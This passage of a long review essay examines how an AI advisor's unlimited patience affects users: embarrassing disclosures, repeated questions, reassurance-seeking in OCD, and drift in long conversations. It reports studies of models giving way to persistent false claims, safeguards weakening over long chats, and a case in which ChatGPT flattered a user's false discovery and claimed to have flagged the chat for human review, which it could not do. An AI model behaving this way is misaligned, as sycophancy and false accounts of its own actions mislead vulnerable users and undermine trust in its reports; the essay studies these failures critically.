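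Advice on a personal problem depends on what the person reveals as well as how much they ask. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem like heavy credit card debt. For some, the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, and for others it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human, but when the cause was embarrassing, most preferred an AI.

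A second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisors were. People chose the AI when the problem was embarrassing enough or the AI was competent enough. Sussman and Yang conclude that people weigh an advisor's expertise against the risk of being judged. Together, these two factors were a better predictor of whether people would disclose a problem than either was alone.

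The third experiment asked people to describe an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and paid them more for disclosing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% when writing to an AI. This suggests that they felt less need to defend themselves to the AI, but fewer justifications do not necessarily mean more information. A justification such as "I spent the money because I was lonely after the divorce" can include details a good advisor would want to know.

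These experiments concern judgment, and none tested what happens when an advisor loses patience. In terms of the stopping rule, they show that it becomes easier to start asking. A participant in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health chatbots, came closer to describing patience. This person told the system things they "wouldn't want to bother" friends with, but also felt comfortable because it was not a person. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), 17 of 24 people who used AI for emotional support chose it partly because they felt safer from judgment and from having their information passed on.

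Not everyone expects a person to judge them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), about 1,900 participants were, on average, more comfortable sharing an emotional experience with an AI than with a human partner. But those who chose to share with a human thought humans were as non-judgmental as AI and better at keeping confidences, so they wouldn't expect to avoid any judgment by switching to an AI.

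A machine can also make people feel embarrassed. Kim, Zhang and Park (2018), in *Don't Want to Look Dumb?*, tested on-screen helpers that gave hints during puzzles that supposedly measured intelligence. Participants had to find a word that linked three others. Some helpers had a face and a speech bubble, while others looked like an ordinary computer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?* describes the first study, in which 187 people received hints automatically on the harder problems. The humanlike helper caused more embarrassment, but only among people who believed that intelligence is fixed.

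In the second study, 171 students read invented science articles presenting intelligence as either fixed or changeable, then answered questions with the option of taking hints. Students who read that intelligence was fixed took fewer hints and got more answers wrong with the humanlike helper than with the plain one. The other students showed no such difference. Neither helper could become impatient, so patience alone does not remove all social reluctance to accept help.

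These helpers were simple and were used in a test of ability. *Don't Want to Look Dumb?* notes that humanlike features usually increase help-seeking in other settings, so a chatbot that talks like a person may be easier to ask about a holiday than about something the user thinks they should already know.

People may also tell an AI less because they expect it to make less use of what they say. University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of flu-like symptoms or unusual headaches, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. The reports for the chatbot were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for the doctor, and less suitable for judging how urgently someone needed care. This was true even of participants who had the symptoms at the time. The researchers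 suggest that many people think an AI can't grasp the particulars of their case, so they leave out details it might need.

This is compatible with people being franker with an AI about shameful spending. Headaches and flu aren't very embarrassing, so an AI has little embarrassment to remove, and doubts about whether it understands may then matter more. Those doubts don't always lead people to write less. In the tutoring study by Vu and colleagues, seven students gave the supposed AI more explicit detail because they thought a human would pick up their meaning more easily. Three did the opposite, and one of them expected the AI to organise their thoughts for them. How much people disclose seems to depend on what they think the advisor can do with the information as well as on how they think it might react.

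### Whether the advice gets better, and for whom

More questions help only if the person knows what to ask and the answers address the real problem. A doctor who interrupts a rambling account to ask when the pain began may learn more from that one question than a chatbot learns from ten questions the patient thinks to ask. People who have all the time they need to supply missing facts may still not know which facts are missing.

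Studies of medical advice show that much can go wrong in conversations between people and chatbots. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* describes a study in which people who used a chatbot to identify common medical conditions were less likely to get them right than people who used their usual sources. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but less than 35% when people described the situations in conversation. A drop that large can't be due to a lack of medical knowledge alone. The models have since improved, but according to the Gavi article, studies of newer ones suggest the problems remain.

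More conversation may not correct a mistaken belief either. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, describes research that So conducted with Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross on financial misconceptions. A chatbot designed to challenge these beliefs produced a lasting change, but an off-the-shelf chatbot had little more effect than a text box asking people to reflect on why they held the belief. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues showed that liking the advisor does not guarantee an effect.

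Better disclosure should help when people would otherwise have hidden a relevant fact out of shame. A debt advisor who hears only about medical bills may recommend a repayment plan that fails because the client keeps overspending. Admitting the overspending to an AI could lead to a better plan, but the evidence doesn't show this, because Sussman and Yang measured what people preferred and how they described their problems, not whether they ended up with less debt.

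The people who gain most are probably those who find it hardest to ask a person. Suppose the chatbot's answers are worth only half as much as a friend's, so that answer *n* is worth 6/*n*. Someone who asks the chatbot five questions then comes out 8.7 points ahead. If asking the friend carries a social penalty of 4 points per question, they would have gained 8 points from the friend, so the chatbot is slightly better. If the penalty is 1 point, they would have gained 17.4 and do much worse by switching. The chatbot can therefore help a person who has nobody they feel comfortable asking, but give someone with a willing, knowledgeable friend a reason to settle for less useful answers.

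This calculation leaves out the benefits some people get from the social pressure of asking another person. The student who tried harder for a human tutor gained something from that pressure, and a person who plans a question carefully to avoid wasting a friend's time may answer part of it alone. Patience is likely to be most useful to people who would otherwise have asked too little, provided that they can describe their situation or the advisor asks for what they have left out. The Würzburg researchers recommend that developers have the AI request missing details and show users examples of good descriptions.

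## Asking the same question again

People who ask a chatbot the same question fifteen times may do so for different reasons. Someone who is still learning tends to change the question, asking about notice periods on Monday and pension rights on Wednesday. Someone who hopes for a particular answer usually stops once they get it. Someone who wants relief from a doubt asks again even after a good answer, because the doubt returns. A tireless advisor lets all of them continue, which helps the learner most, though less than it may seem.

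### Learning from repeated answers

Asking again is often sensible. The first explanation may have been too technical, or the person may have since heard that their employer plans to cut jobs. An advisor that explains redundancy pay a fourth time, in simpler words, is doing what a good teacher does. Asking again helps much less when the person has no new facts and counts each answer as further evidence.

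Suppose the person asks several times how many days it would take to find a new job, and averages the answers. Let *s* be the variance of one answer's error, which is roughly the average squared error, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two answers. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that every answer is wrong by the same amount. For *n* answers with equal variance and equal correlation:

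variance of the average = s(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Splitting each error into two parts makes the formula easier to follow. One part is shared by all the answers and has variance *rs*, and the other is specific to each answer and has variance (1 − *r*)*s*. Averaging divides the variance of the specific part by *n*, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but it doesn't change the shared part. Adding *rs* and (1 − *r*)*s*/*n* gives the formula.

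In the table, *s* is 100, so a single answer is typically wrong by about ten days. All the values are illustrative, and each person is assumed to be as accurate as the model.

| Answers averaged | One model, r = 0.8 | Different people, r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 86.7 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 82 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 80 | 20 |

Averaging ten answers from the model gives an error variance of 82, or a typical error of about nine days. Averaging answers from three people gives a variance of about 47, or a typical error of just under seven days. Whatever the correlation between answers, the second one provides half of the total reduction in variance that repetition can achieve. Someone who wants a better estimate might therefore ask the chatbot twice and then ask somebody else.

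Errors repeat because the model's weights stay the same from one chat to the next. If the model learned from hiring figures from a boom, every estimate will probably be too short. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in competition mathematics, notes that a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes on each attempt, and calculates that at a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent ones. At the table's correlation of 0.8, ten answers are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

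Asking another chatbot the same question may help less than people expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Multiple-choice questions can include a tempting wrong option that misleads every model, so errors in open-ended advice may be less alike.

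People who ask themselves the same question twice have a similar problem. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess the answers to factual questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But an immediate second guess brought only about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a second guess three weeks later brought about a third. Waiting before returning to a question may therefore help more than asking again at once.

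Looking at the question from another side can also help. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and then estimate again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) summarises this work as showing that reconsidering from a different premise increases the gain from averaging. By analogy, a person who has heard several arguments for quitting could ask the chatbot for the best case for staying. If the answer includes something the earlier ones left out, such as a bonus due in March, it may lower *r*.

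This may not work as well for models as it does for people. *Model Capability Dominates* tested giving different reasoning strategies to different attempts to make their errors less alike, and found that this failed in competition mathematics. A case for staying is also one-sided by design, so the person should use it to find missing considerations, not as another verdict. Information the model doesn't have, such as what a current employee thinks of the new company, is more likely to correct an error that all its answers share.

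### Why agreement raises confidence

If the errors in ten answers were independent, the average of the answers would have a variance of 10, so it would typically be wrong by about three days. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about nine days. This is slightly better than a single answer, but someone who mistakes the ten answers for independent opinions will be far too confident in their average.

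People seem to make this mistake with human advice. In *Spurious consensus and opinion revision* (2009), Ilan Yaniv and colleagues had people estimate the calories in foods, then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The researchers showed some participants randomly chosen estimates and showed others estimates chosen to be close to their own first one. The estimates chosen this way agreed with one another, and participants who saw them became more confident but less accurate.

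A chatbot can make this mistake easier because its answers seldom look like repeats. A friend who says "I told you on Tuesday, about three months" is clearly repeating an earlier opinion. In a new chat, the model may give the same figure but word it differently and reorder the reasons, so the answer seems like a fresh assessment. Patience matters here only because it lets the user collect many answers that agree.

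### Asking until the answer fits

Some people already know what they want to hear. If each independent reply has a probability *p* of giving the preferred answer, the probability that all *n* replies fail to give it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of getting it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot has a 30% chance of agreeing that the person should quit tomorrow, asking twice gives the person a 51% chance of getting that answer at least once, and asking five times gives an 83% chance. If the chance per reply is 10%, asking five times gives a 41% chance.

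Agreement that comes from asking repeatedly is poor evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot recommends quitting 70% of the time when quitting is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that quitting is right should raise that to 70% if they ask once and the chatbot recommends it. If they ask five times and remember only that the chatbot agreed at some point, they should raise it to just 55%, because the chatbot would probably have agreed at least once whether or not quitting was right.

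Real replies are correlated, which makes repeated answers poor evidence but also protects users by making a preferred answer harder to get. If a perfectly consistent model would endorse 30% of such plans, someone whose plan is among the other 70% can ask five times without hearing a yes. However, people rarely repeat a question word for word. On the third try they may leave out their lack of savings and dwell on their terrible manager, which raises *p*. Some models also become more likely to agree each time the user objects.

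People can also ask several friends for advice, but a friend remembers having said no. Blunden and colleagues found that asking others may also offend the friend. A new AI chat usually has no record of earlier refusals unless the service carries over memories.

Clinicians' accounts suggest that some people do search for a satisfying answer. Karr, a psychologist who treats anxiety, lists "finding creative ways to ask ChatGPT" about causing harm among the habits that trap people in a cycle of doubt. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes Hailey (a pseudonym), a patient in her mid-20s with anxiety and depression. Hailey asked ChatGPT whether an email sounded aggressive, revised it and asked "How about now?", often several times. The revisions may have improved the email, so the repetition alone doesn't show that she only wanted approval.

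Hailey knew that chatbots tend to agree with users. She told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers and then asked "Are you just saying that?" When it warned her that an answer would be hard to read, she found the answer more credible, but still asked for confirmation. Someone who suspects that a chatbot agrees too easily may value its agreement less and ask for reassurance about the agreement itself.

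People can also steer an answer without asking more than once. In *The narrow search effect* (2025), Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky found that people often choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, with both search engines and AI chatbots. Someone who types "signs that it is time to quit" may get the answer they want on the first try. This problem is probably more common than deliberately asking again until the preferred answer comes, and an impatient advisor would not prevent it.

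### Asking to relieve doubt

The harm from endless answers is easiest to see in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which affects about 2.3% of Americans at some point in their lives. People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and repeat certain actions (compulsions) to relieve the distress. Reassurance seeking, or asking repeatedly to relieve doubt rather than to learn something new, can be a compulsion.

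A person doubts whether a mark on their skin is harmless and asks someone. The answer brings relief, which makes them more likely to ask the next time they feel the same distress. Then the doubt returns, perhaps as "but did I describe it properly?", and they ask again. Each answer ends the discomfort early, so the person has little chance to learn that they could have lived with the uncertainty. The leading behavioural treatment, exposure and response prevention, has people face what triggers the fear without performing the compulsion. Relatives who keep answering usually mean well, but their answers tend to make the symptoms worse.

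Relatives also get tired of giving reassurance. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* (Friars and Flynn, 2025), a letter to a psychiatric journal, contrasts people's "inherently finite patience" with the seemingly limitless courtesy of chatbots. Friars and Flynn suggest that chatbots may sustain cycles of reassurance-seeking that would once have ended by themselves. The letter is clinical opinion without data, but it states the case against unlimited patience clearly.

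In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) looked for such cycles in 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. Of these, 31 described compulsions involving AI, such as asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions. Another 35 described obsessions about AI, such as a fear of being falsely accused of using it to cheat. Most posts were negative about AI, though one person said that asking it always helped end a spiral of worry.

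Several posters had turned to AI to spare the people around them. One wrote that friends probably thought the poster was better because the annoying questions had stopped, but the poster was now asking ChatGPT instead. Another used it to avoid constantly asking their parents. These are among the most direct accounts of how an AI's patience changes behavior, since fear of wearing people out had limited how much the posters asked. They also show that friends who no longer hear the questions can't notice that the person is unwell.

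The study can't show how common this is among people with OCD. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI or ChatGPT, took those the site ranked as most relevant, and classified them without a second reviewer. The diagnoses were self-reported, and people who use AI without trouble have less reason to post about it. The paper's collection date of January 2025 must also be a mistake, since seven of the posts are from 2026.

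People could seek reassurance online endlessly before chatbots existed. For *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues conducted interviews in 2024 with 24 adults who said they had OCD. Participants described compulsively checking search engines, social media, health websites and a sex offender register. One felt a little better on finding an answer, but kept looking until they had many more possible illnesses to worry about, and finally messaged a doctor. Another was rarely satisfied because different websites gave different answers.

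The researchers recruited these participants through OCD organisations and research registries, so they may not represent others with the disorder. The study includes language models among the technologies that can feed reassurance seeking, but its detailed examples of searching for answers involve older technologies. It therefore supports the idea that unlimited information can sustain the cycle, but it doesn't show that chatbots are worse than those technologies. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2026) drew on the same interviews and reported that participants thought AI could not match a clinician's reassurance. One of Barkhuff's posters, however, found ChatGPT harder to stop using than Google because it answered the exact worry. If that explanation is right, how well the answer fits the worry matters as well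 as the advisor's patience.

A teaching case from the SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use shows how even sound answers can do harm. It concerns Ashton, a 17-year-old with OCD whose father had been treated for skin cancer. Before therapy, Ashton spent about three hours a day checking his skin. After a year of therapy he was much better, but he later relapsed over two months in which he was secretly uploading photographs of marks on his skin to an AI. The AI said the marks were not obviously concerning. Each answer relieved him briefly, until a new mark worried him again.

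The case notes describe the AI's answers as measured and medically reasonable, so the trouble did not come from false information or flattery. Ashton also insisted that he saw the AI as a tool like Google search, not a friend. This makes patience and constant availability more plausible causes than agreement or warmth. But it is unclear from the notes whether Ashton is a real patient or a composite, and a relapse could equally have led to the AI use.

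### The "supernormal" hypothesis

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) suggests that AI may be a supernormal stimulus for reassurance. The term comes from animal research. Herring gull chicks peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one, because the fake exaggerates the feature they respond to. Similarly, a relative asked whether the door is locked may hesitate and will answer only once or twice, while a chatbot can sound certain and keep adjusting its answer until it fits the person's doubt.

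In this account, five things affect how well an advisor's reassurance calms someone: its speed, its certainty, how closely it fits the fear, how much effort it takes to get and how often the advisor will repeat it. Only the last is strictly patience. Zaboski and colleagues add that a person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would interfere with treatment in the same way. A patient AI that declined to offer certainty should do less harm.

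Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on. They propose varying the properties of the answers while keeping the source the same. An experiment that limited how often some participants could repeat a question, while keeping the speed and certainty of the answers fixed, would come close to isolating the effect of patience.

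Tests suggest that current chatbots often give people the certainty they are seeking. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, gave four models 360 prompts based on Reddit posts that sought reassurance. An AI judge found excessive certainty in 68% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% from GPT-5.4 and at least 96% from two open models. It found that the models pointed out the reassurance seeking in only 19% to 38% of replies. This matters because a patient advisor won't sigh at a repeated question as a friend might, but it could point out the pattern instead. Wang collected only one reply per prompt, so a model might do better by the tenth time a user asks. The judge was GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested.

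Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots, mostly from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems playing users with mental health problems. The chatbots' concerning behaviour was least severe with users who had OCD and users who wanted reassurance, and most severe with users in psychosis or mania. Severity scores rose as conversations went on, though more gradually for users with OCD.

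Wang counted any excessive certainty, while Weilnhammer and colleagues rated, on a ten-point scale, how harmful the behaviour looked. An answer such as "that mark is nothing to worry about" could count as excessive certainty and still look harmless. If the clinical theory is right, the harm comes from repeating such answers dozens of times, and a study of conversations with at most ten turns would miss most of it.

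### Unlimited hints in tutoring software

Students without a disorder also misuse unlimited help. Some mathematics tutoring programs offer a series of hints for each step of a problem, and the last hint gives the answer. A student can click through the series in seconds without a reprimand. In *Limitations of Student Control* (2000), Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found that students using a geometry tutor often hurried past the explanations to the final hint. Students also often failed to ask for help when they needed it, even though the software couldn't get annoyed.

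In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Ryan Baker and colleagues observed students to see how "gaming the system" affected their learning. Gaming included clicking through hints to get the answer and guessing systematically. Students who often did this scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge. No other off-task behaviour in the classroom was nearly as strongly linked to poor learning.

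Poor learning could also cause gaming, since a student who feels lost may see no other way to finish. Ido Roll and colleagues later added feedback to teach students to use hints more sensibly. The students' use of help improved, but they did not learn more geometry. This weakens the case that overusing hints was the main thing holding them back.

How students use the answer seems to matter. Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines found in 2008 that students who spent longer thinking after they reached the final hint tended to learn more. Those students may have used the answer as a worked example and explained it to themselves. Unlimited help doesn't have to prevent learning, but it lets students skip the thinking that produces it. They could skip it only because the software revealed the answer, and a tutor could be just as patient without revealing it.

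### How far this applies to ordinary decisions

The clinical findings apply only partly to someone who is wondering whether to leave a job. A person with OCD who asks about a harmless mark for the twentieth time usually has the relevant facts already, but the person with the job may not, and can learn new ones every day. Karr also points out that everyone needs reassurance once in a while and that it can help people move forward, so talking about the decision ten times in a hard week is not a symptom.

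Hailey's case is closer to ordinary life. She did not have OCD, and she had held a job and done well at university without AI. She used ChatGPT several times a day when she was applying to graduate schools or going through a breakup, but could go days without it when life was more settled. She asked it whether she should have heard from the schools by now, which it couldn't know, and the answers increased her distress. She didn't ask it about choosing gifts or planning a birthday, because she trusted her own judgment there. ChatGPT's patience was available for both kinds of question, so patience alone can't explain her reliance. It may instead have removed a limit on how often she asked the questions that came from self-doubt.

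Armstrong notes that using ChatGPT in place of friends left the patient with no stopping point, and that her confidence in her own judgment fell over time. The report covers one patient and uses no standardised measures, so it can't show that the AI caused this. It suggests that the cycle may affect people whom a study of OCD would not include.

Zaboski and colleagues distinguish between using AI to support a task, where the person stops when the task is finished, and using it for reassurance, where the person stops when the answer feels right. This distinction also applies outside the clinic. Someone thinking of quitting a job can stop asking about the notice period once they find it in the contract, but if they want to feel certain about quitting, they may never be able to stop, because no advisor knows how the new job will turn out.

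The classroom findings apply best to decisions people will face again. Someone who has a chatbot interpret every contract may never learn to read one, just as a student who clicks through to the last hint may not learn the geometry. For a decision that comes up once in ten years, getting it right matters more than getting better at it. Students also have a reason to rush through problems a teacher has set, whereas people usually care how their own lives turn out. They may still rush when they are tired and an immediate verdict is easier than another hour of thought.

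## What long conversations do to the advice and to the person

Someone deciding whether to leave a job may send a chatbot forty messages in one chat over a week. By the end, both the chatbot's advice and the person's own opinion may have changed. Researchers have studied both changes, mostly by varying how long a conversation runs or what the AI says in it. Their experiments bear on patience indirectly, because an impatient advisor would have ended many of these conversations early.

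### How a reply depends on what came before

A language model computes each reply from the conversation so far, so the advice it gave on Monday is only one of the things that shape its answer on Sunday. Suppose the chatbot advised waiting until the person had three months' savings, and the person has since written "you don't understand how bad it is" six times. These objections add no facts about savings, but they change the text the model continues, and a concession is one natural continuation. Training can make a concession more likely, because developers tune models partly on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly.

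A model that ignored earlier messages would be no use either. If the person mentions on Wednesday that their employer is offering a redundancy payment, the advice may need to change. A constant advisor would reconsider because of the payment, but not because the person complained for the sixth time.

### Giving way under repeated disagreement

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long models hold a correct position against a user who never gives up. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user, who sincerely believed something false and never changed its mind. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weighing them, when they actually sense the cars' metal. After each reply, the user wrote a one-sentence challenge to what the tested model had just said. Every challenge had to contain a new argument, but the user's 24 tactics were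 plain disagreement and 23 fallacies, such as appealing to what everybody knows. The exchange could last up to 25 turns.

A judge model scored each reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for stating the user's false belief as a general truth. Tang and colleagues call a score of 0 a collapse. Under this strict criterion, a reply that advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them did not count as a collapse, because it did not quite assert that everyone was.

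The researchers used 100 questions based on false claims and 100 advice requests based on stereotypes. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed by a given turn.

| Model | False facts: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
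| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include between 2 and 8 conversations per model in which even the first reply lacked the correct fact. In a test that stopped at five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra would have looked completely reliable on stereotypes, and Gemini and DeepSeek would have looked equally reliable on facts, though Gemini collapsed far more often over the next five turns.

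The risk of collapse per turn seems to fall as a conversation goes on. After five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had not collapsed in 75 of the factual conversations, and it collapsed in 20 of those (27%) over the next five. After twenty turns, it had not collapsed in 42, and it collapsed in 7 of those (17%) by the end. The remaining questions are probably the ones on which the model was least likely to collapse from the start, so the slower rate doesn't mean that a user's persistence has stopped working.

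A drop in the score did not reliably predict a later collapse, so the results fit poorly with the idea that small concessions gradually lead to larger ones. Models sometimes made a partial concession and then returned to the correct position, and the more resistant models did this more often.

Models usually still have the right answer when they collapse. Some write out their reasoning before they reply, and the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues examined, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek collapsed on turn 12. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out, so the user could not have told from it that the model still had the right answer.

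The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional challenges, the highest rate for any type, compared with 20.0% of challenges based on bad logic and 21.6% of plain disagreements. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when a model's position was already weakening. But people asking about a miserable job or a failing relationship will often write emotionally without meaning it as a tactic.

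Real users would probably cause fewer collapses than the simulated user did. When the researchers replaced the adaptive challenges with fixed scripts, DeepSeek's collapse rate after five turns fell from 50% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the models, including itself, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample of 100. Several developers have since released newer models, which may take longer to collapse.

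The study has no human comparison, but few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. By the sixth, a friend would say "look it up" and change the subject. Impatience can protect a correct position by ending the argument before the advisor gives way.

### When the user only makes suggestions

Users can also lead a model away from a good answer without arguing. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers then offered the other wrong options one at a time, asking each time whether the model would keep its answer or switch. A patient does something similar by asking whether the pain could be an ulcer, then gallstones, then something they read about online.

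Across 17 models, average accuracy on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam was 57.4% when the models saw all the options together and 41.0% when the options came one by one. GPT-5.2, the best model in the study, fell only slightly, from 90.5% to 89.8%. GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 80.0% on the same questions, and from 69.2% to 52.5% on difficult real cases from medical journals.

Much of this loss could occur even if the model is no more likely to give in to later suggestions than to the first. If it keeps the right answer 95% of the time when someone suggests an alternative, it will still have that answer only 81% of the time after four suggestions (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). A patient advisor lets people make more suggestions, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

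Models did worse in another version, in which Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer and the model should have kept rejecting every option. GPT-5.2 did so to the end on 69.5% of the exam questions and 49.0% of the journal cases. The paper reports a much steeper decline here than in accuracy, but its tables list identical starting scores for the two tasks for all 17 models, so the size of the decline is doubtful. The final rates don't depend on those starting scores and are low enough to worry a patient who keeps proposing diagnoses.

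A model's agreement is useful only if the model accepts good suggestions more often than bad ones. On the journal cases, after correctly rejecting one wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.2 accepted the right one 92.9% of the time and another wrong one 20.1% of the time. The figures were 94.4% and 53.0% for GPT-4o, and both were 47.2% for the open model Qwen 3 32B. If a patient's next guess has a 50% chance of being right, GPT-5.2's agreement should raise that to 82% and GPT-4o's to 64%, while Qwen's should leave it at 50%. These models had to pick an answer directly in a fixed format, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use can explain its doubts or ask for a test result.

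### Safeguards over many messages

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

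OpenAI described its countermeasures in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, because a question that looks harmless on its own may not be harmless after such signs. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another in rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

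In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, they improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI did not give the rates behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

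The tests also covered only acute danger, so they show little about a chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a bad career plan. But they suggest that a long conversation can make an advisor safer as well as less reliable. After hours of conversation, an advisor has seen more warning signs and can respond to them if its developers have trained it to.

Allan Brooks was a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. In 2025 he began discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT, and over a long exchange he wrongly came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that it was.

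*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses, with Brooks's permission, the transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to more than a million words over nearly a month. ChatGPT had told Brooks he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised this was false and wanted to report it, ChatGPT claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability.

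One case can't show how often this happens. The harm to Brooks came from false agreement rather than patience, since a patient and consistent advisor would have told him fifty times that the formula was not what he thought. But patience mattered because it let him ask fifty times and get an answer every time. A mathematician he knew might have given him one discouraging reply and then stopped answering, which would have been less pleasant but much better for him.

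### When the chatbot moves more than the person

The simulated user and Brooks are unusual cases. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people for *Beyond One-Way Influence*, which measured how far the person and the chatbot each shifted in an ordinary disagreement. Some participants spent at least ten minutes debating a topic, such as GPS trackers for children, with GPT-4o, which the researchers had set to oppose their view. A control group instead read a fixed statement of the opposing case.

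On a five-point scale, participants who debated the chatbot changed their opinion by an average of 0.87 points, barely more than the 0.75 points in the control group. The chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points, or 1.48 when it had information about the participant. It usually moved closer to neutral without switching sides. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated how much.

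This could mislead someone who wants a second opinion. A person might defend the plan to quit, hear the chatbot object, and an hour later find that it has few objections left. They may conclude that the plan survived criticism, when the chatbot dropped much of its criticism because they kept defending the plan. Some of their arguments may have been good, in which case the chatbot was right to change its position. Jiang and colleagues did not judge whether each change was justified.

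*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a judge model to classify the tested model's position on every turn of a five-turn conversation. In a sample of 289 conversations across ten models, the position stayed the same throughout in only 31.5%. In 26.6%, the model began by staying neutral or declining to answer and ended by agreeing with the claim under discussion. The user in such a conversation gets a different answer on turn 5 than on turn 1, though the later answer isn't necessarily worse advice.

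### How far a conversation can change someone's mind

People do change their minds when an AI has strong evidence on its side. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. Some then talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them to drop the belief by answering that evidence. The others discussed an unrelated topic.

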